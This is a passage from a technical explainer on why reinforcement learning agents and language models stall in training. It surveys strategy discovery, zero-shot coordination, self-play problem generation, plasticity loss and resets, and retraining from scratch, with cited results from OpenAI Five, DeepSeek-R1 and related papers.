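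Reward randomisation requires someone to know which parts of the reward to vary. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) avoid this requirement in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. Their method, RSPO, trains policies one after another. A new policy earns the game's reward only in episodes that the earlier policies would be unlikely to produce. In other episodes, it earns a bonus for behaving differently. For example, once one policy has learned to collect apples, the next must find another way to earn the game's reward.

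Over 20 rounds of Monster-Hunt, RSPO found four kinds of strategy: eating apples, waiting for the monster together in a corner, waiting together at an edge, and chasing it together, which is the best. Restarting ordinary training 20 times produced only apple-eating. Reward randomisation found all four strategies except waiting at an edge. But RSPO depends on a useful measure of how strategies differ. It never found the chase when its bonus rewarded only unfamiliar actions and not unfamiliar patterns of reward.

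### Conventions that strangers do not share

A pair of agents can also reach an equilibrium that scores well but works only with each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each choose a lever, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and gets 1. But an agent from another pair has probably settled on a different lever, so agents from different pairs get about 0.11 on average when they play together. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which stands out because it is the only one with a different reward.

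Other-Play leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of the game during training. It shuffles the labels of the nine equal levers independently for each agent, so the two agents can no longer reliably pick the same one, and the 0.9 lever becomes their best option.

The researchers tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about the cards they see. The maximum score is 25. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so agents trained with Other-Play saw shuffled colours. Some agents were also trained to predict whether cards were playable.

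| Training | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the first column, ordinary self-play nearly solves the game with a familiar partner. It was never trained to play with strangers, so its poor scores with them do not show that it was stuck at a local optimum.

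Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. The members averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The result is encouraging but covers only one small group and one game.

Other-Play needs to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and these can be hard to find. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) obtained competitive results without this information by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried k-level reasoning without success, so the implementation seems to matter. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns the interchangeable parts during training.

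### Language models that write their own problems

Self-play for language models often uses two copies of the same model. The proposer writes problems and the solver answers them. In R-Zero, a widely used version from 2025, the proposer trains first while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each problem several times, and s is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

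min(s, 1 − s)

minus a penalty for similar wording within the same batch. An even split between two answers earns 0.5, while nine matching answers out of ten earn 0.1. The solver then trains on problems in a middle range of s, with its own most common answer treated as correct, and the cycle repeats.

This resembles choosing levels by learnability, but s measures agreement instead of success. The proposer can earn as much reward for a vague question that divides the solver's answers as for a difficult one with a clear answer. Once it finds a template that reliably produces such vague questions, early success narrows its search to that template.

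*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language is especially prone to this because it has no equivalent of a game's rules. In a game, an opponent usually has to play better to remain difficult. But a proposer can keep earning reward with superficial variations on one question, because nothing outside the two models checks that the question is hard or even makes sense.

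The penalty for similar wording does not prevent repeated problems. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Diverse* that the penalty ignores earlier batches and compares words, not the reasoning a problem requires. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits may need the same calculation as one about the wheels of vehicles. They asked GPT-4o whether R-Zero's new questions were equivalent to similar earlier ones, and found that the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average maths score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to the untrained model's 42.6.

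### Two ways to keep the problems varied

R-Diverse keeps a record of past questions and penalises the proposer for repeating them. It compares questions by their underlying reasoning. One model translates each question into a short computer program with generic variable names, and another converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar numbers. The penalty increases as a new question gets closer to the most similar past question, and to past questions on average. R-Diverse also mixes old problems into training so that the solver does not forget earlier skills.

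With R-Diverse, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached an average maths score of 52.6. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5, compared with R-Zero's best of 54.7. The smaller model scored 49.6 without the record of past questions and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. R-Diverse reduced repetition, but 53% of its questions were still repeats at the end, according to GPT-4o.

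Vocabulary dropout restricts the proposer's words instead. For each batch, it blocks a random selection of tokens, apart from those needed for formatting. The selection keeps changing, so the proposer cannot rely on one fixed phrasing. Dineen and colleagues blocked either 15% or 25% of tokens and averaged the results over three runs:

| Tokens blocked | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
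|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model clearly benefited from dropout, while the smaller one gained little from the weaker setting and did worse with the stronger one. Without dropout, most of the larger model's collapse happened between the first and second rounds. By the end, only 6.4% of its problems were in the target range of difficulty, compared with 17.6% when 25% of tokens were blocked. Dropout may therefore have helped partly by producing more usable problems, and not only more varied ones.

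To test the problems separately from the training loop, the researchers took the final problem sets from the 8-billion-parameter runs and kept only the problems whose answers an outside model confirmed. They then trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the vocabulary-dropout problems averaged 41.3, and the one trained on the ordinary problems averaged 38.2. This is good evidence that dropout improved the problems themselves, though it doesn't show how much of the gain came from their variety and how much from their number.

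The two papers used different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. They also differ on how much damage repetition does. Li and colleagues' smaller R-Zero model lost nearly all its gains by the fifth round, while Dineen and colleagues' smaller model without dropout was still eight points above its untrained version. Dineen and colleagues treated the proposer's stated answer as correct, instead of the solver's most common answer, which may explain some of the difference.

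Another option is to return to games, as SPIRAL (2025) does by training a language model against copies of itself on zero-sum games such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker. The rules determine which moves are legal and who wins, so a confusing question cannot be mistaken for a difficult one. In Li and colleagues' comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model, SPIRAL raised the average maths score from 42.6 to 47.0. R-Zero and R-Diverse, which train directly on maths problems, did better, with R-Zero reaching 49.1 at its best and R-Diverse 52.6. Fixed rules make the reward reliable, but they do not ensure that self-play will test every weakness, as KataGo's ring-shaped groups show.

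## Networks that lose the ability to learn

KataGo's defended networks trained on many examples of the cyclic attack and still lost to slight variations of it, so having the right data is not always enough. An agent can repeatedly find better behaviour without its policy improving, because its network no longer learns from the data it collects. The learning curve is then as flat as at a local optimum, but better exploration would not improve performance.

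### Comparing an agent with its own best episodes

High regret, a large shortfall from the best possible return, could mean either that the agent never found good behaviour or that it found some and failed to learn it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, separates the two by comparing the policy with the agent's own best experience:

gap = V(best experience) − V(current policy)

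Here V(current policy) is the policy's average return. If the gap is small, the agent has little experience of better behaviour to learn from, so exploration is holding it back. For example, an upside-down half-cheetah that had never run upright would have a small gap, however poor its gait. A large gap means the agent has already produced better behaviour than its policy usually does.

To compare different games, Berseth divides the gap by V(best experience) − V(initial policy). The result is 0 if the policy matches its best experience and 1 if it is no better than when training began.

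Berseth tested PPO and DQN, a value-based method, on Atari games, MinAtar (simplified Atari games) and simulated robots, with four random seeds each. The best experience was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. On a representative set of five Atari games, the normalised gap was about 0.68, so the policies had come only about a third of the way from their initial scores to their best experience. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average return stayed near zero even though the agent regularly had higher-scoring episodes. The simulated half-cheetah robot showed hardly any gap.

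### Could the best episodes be luck?

Suppose an agent's returns follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, and all the variation comes from chance events in the game. The top 5% of its episodes will average about 203, roughly twice the overall average, even if no policy could average more than 100.

Berseth acknowledges that the measure may overestimate what a policy could achieve. For games with random events, Berseth uses the average of the top 5% of episodes instead of the single best one. This reduces the effect of luck but, as the example shows, doesn't remove it. The better evidence comes from fully deterministic MinAtar games, where repeating a sequence of actions always gives the same score. The best sequence in these games still scored well above the policy's average, and more training did not close the gap.

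Some of that gap came from exploration noise. DQN takes occasional random actions during training, which can spoil a good run. When Berseth turned these off in MinAtar's Breakout, the policy scored nearly as high as it had in its top 5% of episodes, so the network had learned more than its average return suggested.

A real gap can also appear while a healthy network is still learning. In the earlier choice between A and B, with rewards of 1 and 2, an agent that picks B 5% of the time averages 1.05, while its top 5% of choices average 2. It may still be well on its way to learning B. Berseth found that a curiosity bonus increased both returns and the gap, and takes this as a sign that learning is the bottleneck. This result is hard to interpret for the same reason, since an agent always has to find better behaviour before it can learn it. The gap also widened with larger networks, which is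 more suggestive of a learning bottleneck because a larger network can express at least as many policies.

The gap therefore shows that the data contains better behaviour, but not whether the network causes the gap. Researchers can test this by training a different network on the same data.

### Primacy bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a policy network and a value network on experience stored in a replay buffer. With nine updates per timestep, the agent learned poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best achievable. It also collected its own data, but its fast start suggests that the first agent's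 data was good enough to learn from.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributes the loss of learning ability to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. The agent's first data come from a nearly random policy. If the network fits them too closely, it learns less from later data, so the policy stays poor and collects more poor data.

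In an experiment designed to show how severely early training can impair later learning, an agent collected 100 timesteps of experience and its networks were updated 100,000 times on them. Ordinary training then resumed, with one update per timestep. After almost a million new timesteps, the agent had still not recovered. The experiment shows that early training can do lasting damage, but because nobody would train an agent this way in practice, it doesn't show how often that happens.

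Primacy bias is one proposed cause of a wider problem, plasticity loss, in which a network becomes worse at learning from new data. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing a trained network with a new one. Both train on the same new task, and L is the error that remains:

plasticity loss = L(old network after training) − L(new network after training)

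### Resetting layers and keeping the data

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reset the last few layers of the network periodically while keeping the replay buffer. They tested it on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of play in each. The underlying method, SPR, is value-based and uses a five-layer network, of which they reset only the final layer. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1:

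| Summary of scores | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the middle half of runs | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Median game | 0.433 | 0.512 |
| Average of all games | 0.578 | 0.911 |

The last row overstates the benefit because more than half of the increase comes from a single game, Up N Down, where the score rose from about 8,900 to 60,200. Resets improved the score in 18 games and lowered it in eight. The first row is less sensitive to extreme results and still shows a gain of about a quarter.

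Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per timestep. These are SAC's scores on ten simulated control tasks, again averaged over the middle half of runs:

| Updates per timestep | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, the agent did best with one update per timestep. Resets let it learn more from each timestep of experience, but it needed at least nine times as many updates to beat the best score without resets. The paper describes resets as requiring no additional computation. This is true of the reset itself, but the settings where resets help most require more computation because they use more updates.

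### Why keeping the data matters

When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the replay buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. When they kept the buffer, the agent usually recovered quickly and often surpassed its previous score. The buffer therefore held the information needed for good behaviour, and the old weights were preventing the agent from using it.

In one task, an agent had to swing a pole upright and balance it, and earned a reward only when the pole was nearly upright. About 2% of its stored episodes reached the goal, yet it made no progress. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. If no episode had reached the goal, the problem would have been exploration, and a reset by itself would have given the agent nothing better to learn from.

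A reset could also work by moving the policy into another basin, in which case the old network might have been at an ordinary local optimum. A bad starting point is an unlikely explanation, because in one of the paper's checks, resetting the layers to their initial values worked almost as well as using new random values. The data in the buffer had changed since the start of training.

Plasticity injection, a later method that Klein and colleagues describe, tests the network's ability to learn more directly. It freezes the last part of the value network, adds a new trainable part and subtracts a frozen copy of that new part:

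Q = old part + new part − copy of new part

The last two terms cancel at first, so the predictions and the policy don't change. If the agent then improves substantially, a different starting policy can't be the cause. Klein and colleagues take such an improvement as confirmation that plasticity loss was holding the agent back.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity during training. They added random offsets to a network's predictions, trained it briefly towards these targets, and recorded the share of the error that this training removed. On the four-legged running task, in most runs that never did better than a random policy, the network had lost nearly all its plasticity. On a humanoid walking task with noisy observations, agents often failed after only mild plasticity loss. Plasticity loss is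 therefore a good explanation for some failed runs but not all.

### Overfitting or runaway value estimates?

Hussing and colleagues (2024) dispute that overfitting to early data causes the damage. They blame value estimates that grow out of control early in training, as Bordne and Biedenkapp explain. The agent has tried few actions by then, so its value network may greatly overestimate an action it has no data on. That overestimate becomes part of the training target for the previous state, so the error can compound.

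Hussing and colleagues limited the size of the features from which the network computes its values. According to Klein and colleagues, agents trained this way could match agents that had skipped the heavy training on a few early samples, even after going through it themselves. This is strong evidence that such training doesn't have to ruin the network, because the agents recovered without discarding any weights.

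Bordne and Biedenkapp found both problems. With noisy observations and no protective measures, SAC's value estimates diverged on the four-legged task, and training did not recover. On the humanoid task the estimates did not diverge, but the agents still did poorly.

### What changes inside the network

Researchers have also looked for signs of plasticity loss inside the network, such as a growing number of inactive units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes such a unit's input below zero for every state the agent visits, its gradient is also zero, so further training on those states does not change its incoming weights. ReDo, a method that resets nearly inactive units, substantially improved DQN on Atari but helped SAC less on simulated robots. Other types of unit are less likely to become inactive, but Klein and colleagues report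 that networks built from them still lose plasticity.

Weights can also grow too large. As an agent improves, its value network has to predict larger returns. This can produce larger errors, and therefore larger gradients, which push the weights up. Larger weights make the error surface more sharply curved, so a step that used to reduce the error may now overshoot. Nikishin and colleagues tried penalising large weights in the agent they had overtrained on 100 timesteps. None of the 11 penalty strengths they tried helped, which suggests that growing weights aren't the whole problem. The test isn't decisive, because such a penalty can itself interfere with learning. In ordinary training, it lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412.

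Sharp curvature does not fully explain the loss of the ability to learn either. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which one method greatly reduced the curvature, but resets earned more reward despite leaving the curvature much higher.

The third sign is a fall in feature rank. The last hidden layer describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and the effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which those features vary. To calculate it, researchers take a table of features for many states and find its singular values, which measure how much the features vary in each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up at least a chosen share of the total. If the share is 90%, the effective rank is 2 for singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 4 for four singular values of 2.5. When the rank is low, quite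 different states can have similar features, which makes it hard for the network to give them different values.

Low rank often accompanies poor performance, but a large study of training from fixed datasets found that the relationship depended on the learning rate and the type of unit. Only a collapse to a very small rank reliably identified agents that had failed to learn.

Inactive units, growing weights and falling rank do not always occur together, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). When they do, it is hard to tell which came first. For example, resetting inactive units raises feature rank, so inactivity may partly cause low rank. Klein and colleagues conclude that researchers have found many correlations but have rarely established causes.

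Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of random noise in a PPO policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. A noisier policy may therefore reach a better solution because it explored more widely or because the noise changed how its network learned.

### Replacing only the least useful units

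Plasticity loss also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., *Nature*, 2024) studied networks that learn a long sequence of tasks. In one benchmark, the network learns to distinguish two categories of photograph, then another two, and so on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarises the result as a complete loss of plasticity within a few million gradient steps. No policy chose the data, so poor exploration cannot explain these failures.

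Their remedy, continual backpropagation, scores every unit by how much it contributes to the network and regularly replaces a small share of the least useful ones, rather than discarding a whole layer. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output. Klein and colleagues call the results promising on small problems and simulated robots, but note that updating every unit's score at every step takes a lot of memory and computation.

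### Do better architectures make resets unnecessary?

A network designed to stay plastic might not need resets. The most common candidate is layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to the units in a layer to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes units less likely to become permanently inactive and helps keep value estimates stable. Klein and colleagues find that general techniques like this often work better than methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity.

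Recent designs for simulated robots, such as BRO and SimBa, combine layer normalisation with residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. They can use much larger value networks without training becoming unstable. But BRO, which set a new record on these tasks, also resets its entire network, and BBF, a leading method for short Atari training, resets its later layers fully and its earlier layers partly. Their results therefore cannot show that architecture can replace resets. Increasing network size alone is not enough either, since Berseth's larger networks left more of their good experience unlearned.

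Bordne and Biedenkapp compared the two remedies by training SAC for a million steps on three simulated robots with layer normalisation, resets, both or neither, using five seeds each. With noise in the observations, resets alone had the best combined score at all three noise levels, ahead of resets with layer normalisation. The advantage of resets over plain SAC grew with the noise. With noise in the actions, the combination did better than resets alone. Neither remedy helped on the easiest task.

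On this evidence, layer normalisation does not replace resets, and using both can make results worse than resets alone. But Bordne and Biedenkapp added layer normalisation to a small standard network, and a large residual network might behave differently. Klein and colleagues also report that the two methods worked particularly well together in an earlier comparison, which is another reason not to generalise from three tasks.

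### The costs of a reset

Performance falls sharply after each reset. On a running task where SAC already did well, the agent recovered within a few thousand steps and gained nothing from the reset. In a simulator the drop wastes a little time, but a physical robot could fall over or damage something.

*AltNet* (2025) describes an alternative that trains several networks and resets them one at a time, so the others keep their skills. Another option is a soft reset, which mixes the old weights with new random ones:

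θ_new = αθ_old + (1 − α)ψ

Here ψ is a fresh set of random weights. If α is too high, the network may not regain its plasticity, and if it is too low, the network may forget what it has learned. Soft resets are safer than full resets for methods such as PPO, which have no replay buffer to relearn from.

Developers also have to choose how often to reset and how much of the network to replace. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets during training, although one was enough on some tasks. With SPR, resetting the final layer worked best and resetting the whole network clearly hurt performance, presumably because the earlier layers had learned to interpret the screen. Resetting the whole network worked well for SAC, which received simple measurements such as joint angles. With one update per timestep, however, SAC scored lower with resets than without. The uncertainty ranges overlap,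 so the true drop may be smaller, but there was no sign of a benefit at that setting.

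## Retraining from scratch

Nikishin and colleagues' resets throw away part of a network and keep its stored experience. Researchers can also start again more completely. A fresh start may discard any of the following:

- the network's weights
- the optimiser's state, meaning the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each update
- the stored data
- human examples that an earlier version imitated
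- habits that the agent formed in an earlier version of the environment

Training can start from scratch in one sense but not in another. A new network trained to imitate the old policy has new weights but the old behavior, and a language model can learn to reason without human examples of reasoning while keeping what it learned from training on web text.

### The arithmetic of restarts

In the two-step task with a single p, training leads to "always A" from any starting point above 2/3. If each run draws its starting p uniformly between 0 and 1, one run ends at this worse solution with probability 1/3. Five independent runs all end there with probability (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or about 0.4%. In general, if a run fails with probability f, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

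1 − fⁿ

Five runs cost five times as much as one, but the researchers only need one success, because they can keep the best policy and discard the rest. (This is a reasonable way to obtain a policy. It is misleading as a way to compare algorithms, for the reasons given earlier about selective reporting.)

The number of runs needed rises quickly when good starting points are rare. In the stag hunt with a penalty of 10, random starting points lead to the better equilibrium once in 72 runs, so it takes 215 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

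The formula also assumes that the runs differ in ways that affect which optimum they reach. Untrained networks tend to act roughly at random, so their starting policies can be very similar. In deep sea, a new policy goes right about half the time, and exact gradients lead to the chest only if it goes right more than about 67% of the time, so a thousand restarts would all learn to go left. Similarly, if the two-step agent's network always started with p between 0.7 and 0.8, all five runs would fail.

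Restarts are more likely to help on some tasks than on others. About a quarter of Ahmed and colleagues' randomly initialised grid policies ended at the smaller reward, so five would all end there about once in 1,000 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues restarted ordinary training 20 times on Monster-Hunt, every run learned to eat apples, the less rewarding strategy. Twenty failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14% per run, but changing the rewards, the starting states or the opponents then makes more sense than restarting again.

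### OpenAI Five and Rerun

A much larger comparison comes from Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game with PPO. It trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, and beat the world champions in April 2019.

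During those months the researchers kept changing the network's inputs and available actions, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. Training a new network after every change would have been too expensive, so they edited the trained network to fit the changed environment while still playing as well as before, a method they call surgery. When they added units to a layer, for example, they set the new units' starting weights the same way continual backpropagation does, so the network's output did not change at first. They phased in some new game features by raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. They performed more than twenty successful surgeries.

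In May 2019 they trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation for updating the network, in petaflop/s-days | 820 | 150 |
| Environment and network design | Changed about every two weeks | Final version throughout |

A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

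### Why did Rerun do better?

Berner and colleagues conclude that the agent they trained using surgery levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach. That is true of these two runs, but the runs differed in much more than their starting weights.

OpenAI Five did most of its training in versions of the environment that were later replaced. The last major update to the game came 17 days before its training finished, whereas Rerun trained only on the final version. For Rerun, the researchers changed four training settings on a simplified schedule based on what they had learned. OpenAI Five's run had included many trial changes, some made by hand under time pressure before a tournament. By the end, OpenAI Five's learning rate was a fifth of the lowest one used for Rerun, so it may have plateaued partly because its learning steps were very small.

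The gap has at least three possible explanations. OpenAI Five may have been in a worse basin, its network may have lost plasticity, or it may not have had enough training under good settings. To separate these, one could train OpenAI Five for another two months with Rerun's settings, and do the same with a new network that had first learned to copy OpenAI Five's policy. If both caught up with Rerun, the settings would be the likely cause. If only the new network caught up, the likely cause would be the old network's weights. If neither did, the strategy itself would be the most likely cause. Nobody has reported this experiment, and OpenAI Five and Rerun were each trained only once.

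Surgery left some harmful parameters behind. The researchers could not easily remove parts of the network, so they left obsolete inputs in place as constants. When someone set 128 leftover parameters to zero while debugging, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The researchers believe training had missed this improvement because the reward, which included bonuses for things other than winning, stayed about the same. If so, training would have done little to preserve the change even if the optimiser had found it.

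An agent's history can also help it. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that its carrier drops on death, so the enemy can pick it up. When the researchers made it available from the start of a fresh run, the agent's skill began to fall as it used the item, while a repeat run with the item banned kept improving. OpenAI Five avoided this problem, having first encountered the Rapier after the researchers had made each character's reward fully shared with its team. They suspect that in the fresh run the item made individual rewards too unpredictable for the value network. Developing the original environment piece by piece may have accidentally given OpenAI Five a useful curriculum.

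Rerun added only 18% to the computation already used, but it was a single restart at the end and relied on code and settings that the researchers had developed with the help of the first agent. By their own rough method, restarting after each of twenty surgeries would have taken about 40 months and 3,000 petaflop/s-days.

### Starting without human examples

Retraining from scratch can also leave out human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random weights, used no human games, and became stronger than the earlier versions.

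AlphaGo Zero's results show that a program can reach the highest level of Go without human games. They are weaker evidence that human games had trapped the earlier versions in a worse strategy, because the training method also changed. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations during training, which gave the network better moves to learn from. A direct test would use that method twice, starting once from random weights and once from a network trained to imitate human players.

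*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. DeepSeek trained two models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with rewards only for correctness and format. The researchers hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration. R1 instead began by imitating thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style, followed by reinforcement learning, a second round of imitation on a broader set of examples, and more reinforcement learning.

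The table gives scores in per cent on two maths competitions (AIME and CNMO), a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), a coding test (LiveCodeBench) and a test of general instructions (AlpacaEval):

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
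| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The third column is the fairest comparison with R1-Zero, since both models had by then had one stage of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was ahead in maths and science and behind in coding. This fits the idea that imitation narrows exploration in some subjects, but the two stages also differed in other ways. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in training, and its performance jumped at that point, while R1's first stage kept the lower limit. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, which it found slightly reduced performance.

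R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Its reward did not depend on the choice of language, so this is another case in which the preferred behaviour would have earned no more reward than the behaviour the model learned.

R1-Zero started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text included a large amount of worked reasoning, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. The base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward. A language model with random weights would produce meaningless text and practically never earn that reward. R1-Zero did skip the extra stage of imitating selected examples of reasoning.

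### Copying the policy into a new network

Retraining can also replace a network's weights while keeping its strategy. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues proposed this in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) because they suspected that the changing data in reinforcement learning does lasting damage to a network.

They first tested the idea on image classification, where no policy affects the data. For the first 1,000 passes through the training set, they gave networks incomplete data or wrong labels and gradually corrected them. They then trained for 1,500 more passes on the full, correct data. These networks ended up almost as accurate on the training images as a network trained on correct data throughout, but they generalised considerably worse to new images.

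Iterated Relearning (ITER) trains an agent with PPO, then trains a new, randomly initialized network to reproduce the old network's action probabilities and value estimates. The weight on imitation fades to zero during this stage, while updates based on reward help prevent a drop in performance. The new network then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Both networks can learn from the same batches of experience, so ITER needs no additional episodes.

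In a task where the agent crosses a series of rooms, ITER earned higher returns than plain PPO over 12 seeds, and its advantage grew with the number of rooms. It also raised the average score on unseen levels of six Procgen games. In Climber, the score on unseen levels rose but the training score did not, which suggests that the new network generalised better rather than finding a better strategy for the training levels. In BigFish, both scores improved.

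Copying a policy into a new network does not reliably free an agent from a local optimum, because the copy starts with much the same behaviour. Copying is more useful when the original network is damaged. Partial resets are less drastic, and in *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) they let a simulated robot keep adapting to changes in friction over 400 million steps.

A new network can also learn from the old agent's data without copying its policy. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects. When a robot usually fails at a step of a task, its stored data contain few successes. The robot also tends to practise from nearly the same arrangement of objects, and its network can overfit to it. The method therefore keeps every successful episode and a random share of the failures, and trains new policy and value networks on them. With 10 successes in 100 episodes,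 keeping a fifth of the failures would raise the share of successes from 10% to 36%. The robot then resumes collecting data with the retrained policy, so improving the policy also improves the data.

### Moving the reference policy

In language-model training, a "reset" often does not change the model's weights. For example, ProRL, a method for prolonged training that Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2025, periodically replaces the reference policy. This is a fixed copy of the model, and the model being trained is penalized for drifting away from it.

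With a fixed reference, the penalty limits how far the ideal policy can move from it. Suppose the reference gives a better answer odds of one to a million against a worse one, and the sharpness factor κ is 5. The ideal policy multiplies those odds by e⁵, or about 148, which brings them to about one to 6,700. If the current model then becomes the new reference, the next stage can multiply the odds by 148 again. After three stages, the better answer would be about three times as likely as the worse one, if each stage reached its ideal policy.

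This cannot fully explain why such resets help, because many developers use a very weak penalty. DeepSeek used a strength of 0.001 for R1-Zero. A fixed reference hardly limits the ideal policy at that strength, but DeepSeek still replaced the reference every 400 steps.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a more practical reason. When the researchers extended one run, its score on a coding test fell sharply. In other runs, progress stopped and the measured distance from the reference policy suddenly jumped. They responded with a "hard reset" that replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimiser's state, which they say restored stability and allowed further progress. Because a hard reset makes both changes at once, an improvement after it could come from either or both. The model keeps its current strategy, so it continues training from where it was instead of starting again.

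### Going back to a checkpoint

A rollback discards only the most recent part of training. In the choice between A and B, if B's probability has fallen from 5% to 0.1%, rolling back to the point where it was 5% raises the share of 64-choice batches that contain at least one B from 6% to 96%. But if nothing else changes, training may well collapse the same way again.

In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a rollback with new settings. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Their program treats training as collapsed when, over several checks in a row, entropy has fallen sharply and the average score for correct answers has stopped changing. Requiring both signs keeps the program from reacting to a fall in entropy that comes from the model getting better.

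After one such collapse, the researchers restored the model and the optimiser's state from step 20, strengthened the entropy bonus and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run did better on validation questions than the original continuation. Redoing five steps took roughly two hours of generating answers, compared with nearly ten hours for all 25.

The experiment does not show how much the rollback contributed, because the entropy bonus and the learning rate changed at the same time. A useful comparison would apply the new settings to the collapsed model without rolling it back. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The resumed model scored 42.3% on validation with 75 rounds of tool use, but 35.7% in the formal evaluation, which had a limit of 50 rounds. Part of any improvement over earlier validation scores could therefore come from a higher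 limit on rounds.

### The case for reusing earlier agents

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that researchers start from scratch too often. They estimate that replicating AlphaStar would cost several million dollars, and that even running the standard set of more than 50 Atari games five times each takes over 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. If every new idea requires a full restart, only a few well-funded laboratories can work on hard problems. Large projects already avoid restarts. For example, the team that trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube usually initialised new networks by having them imitate earlier ones.

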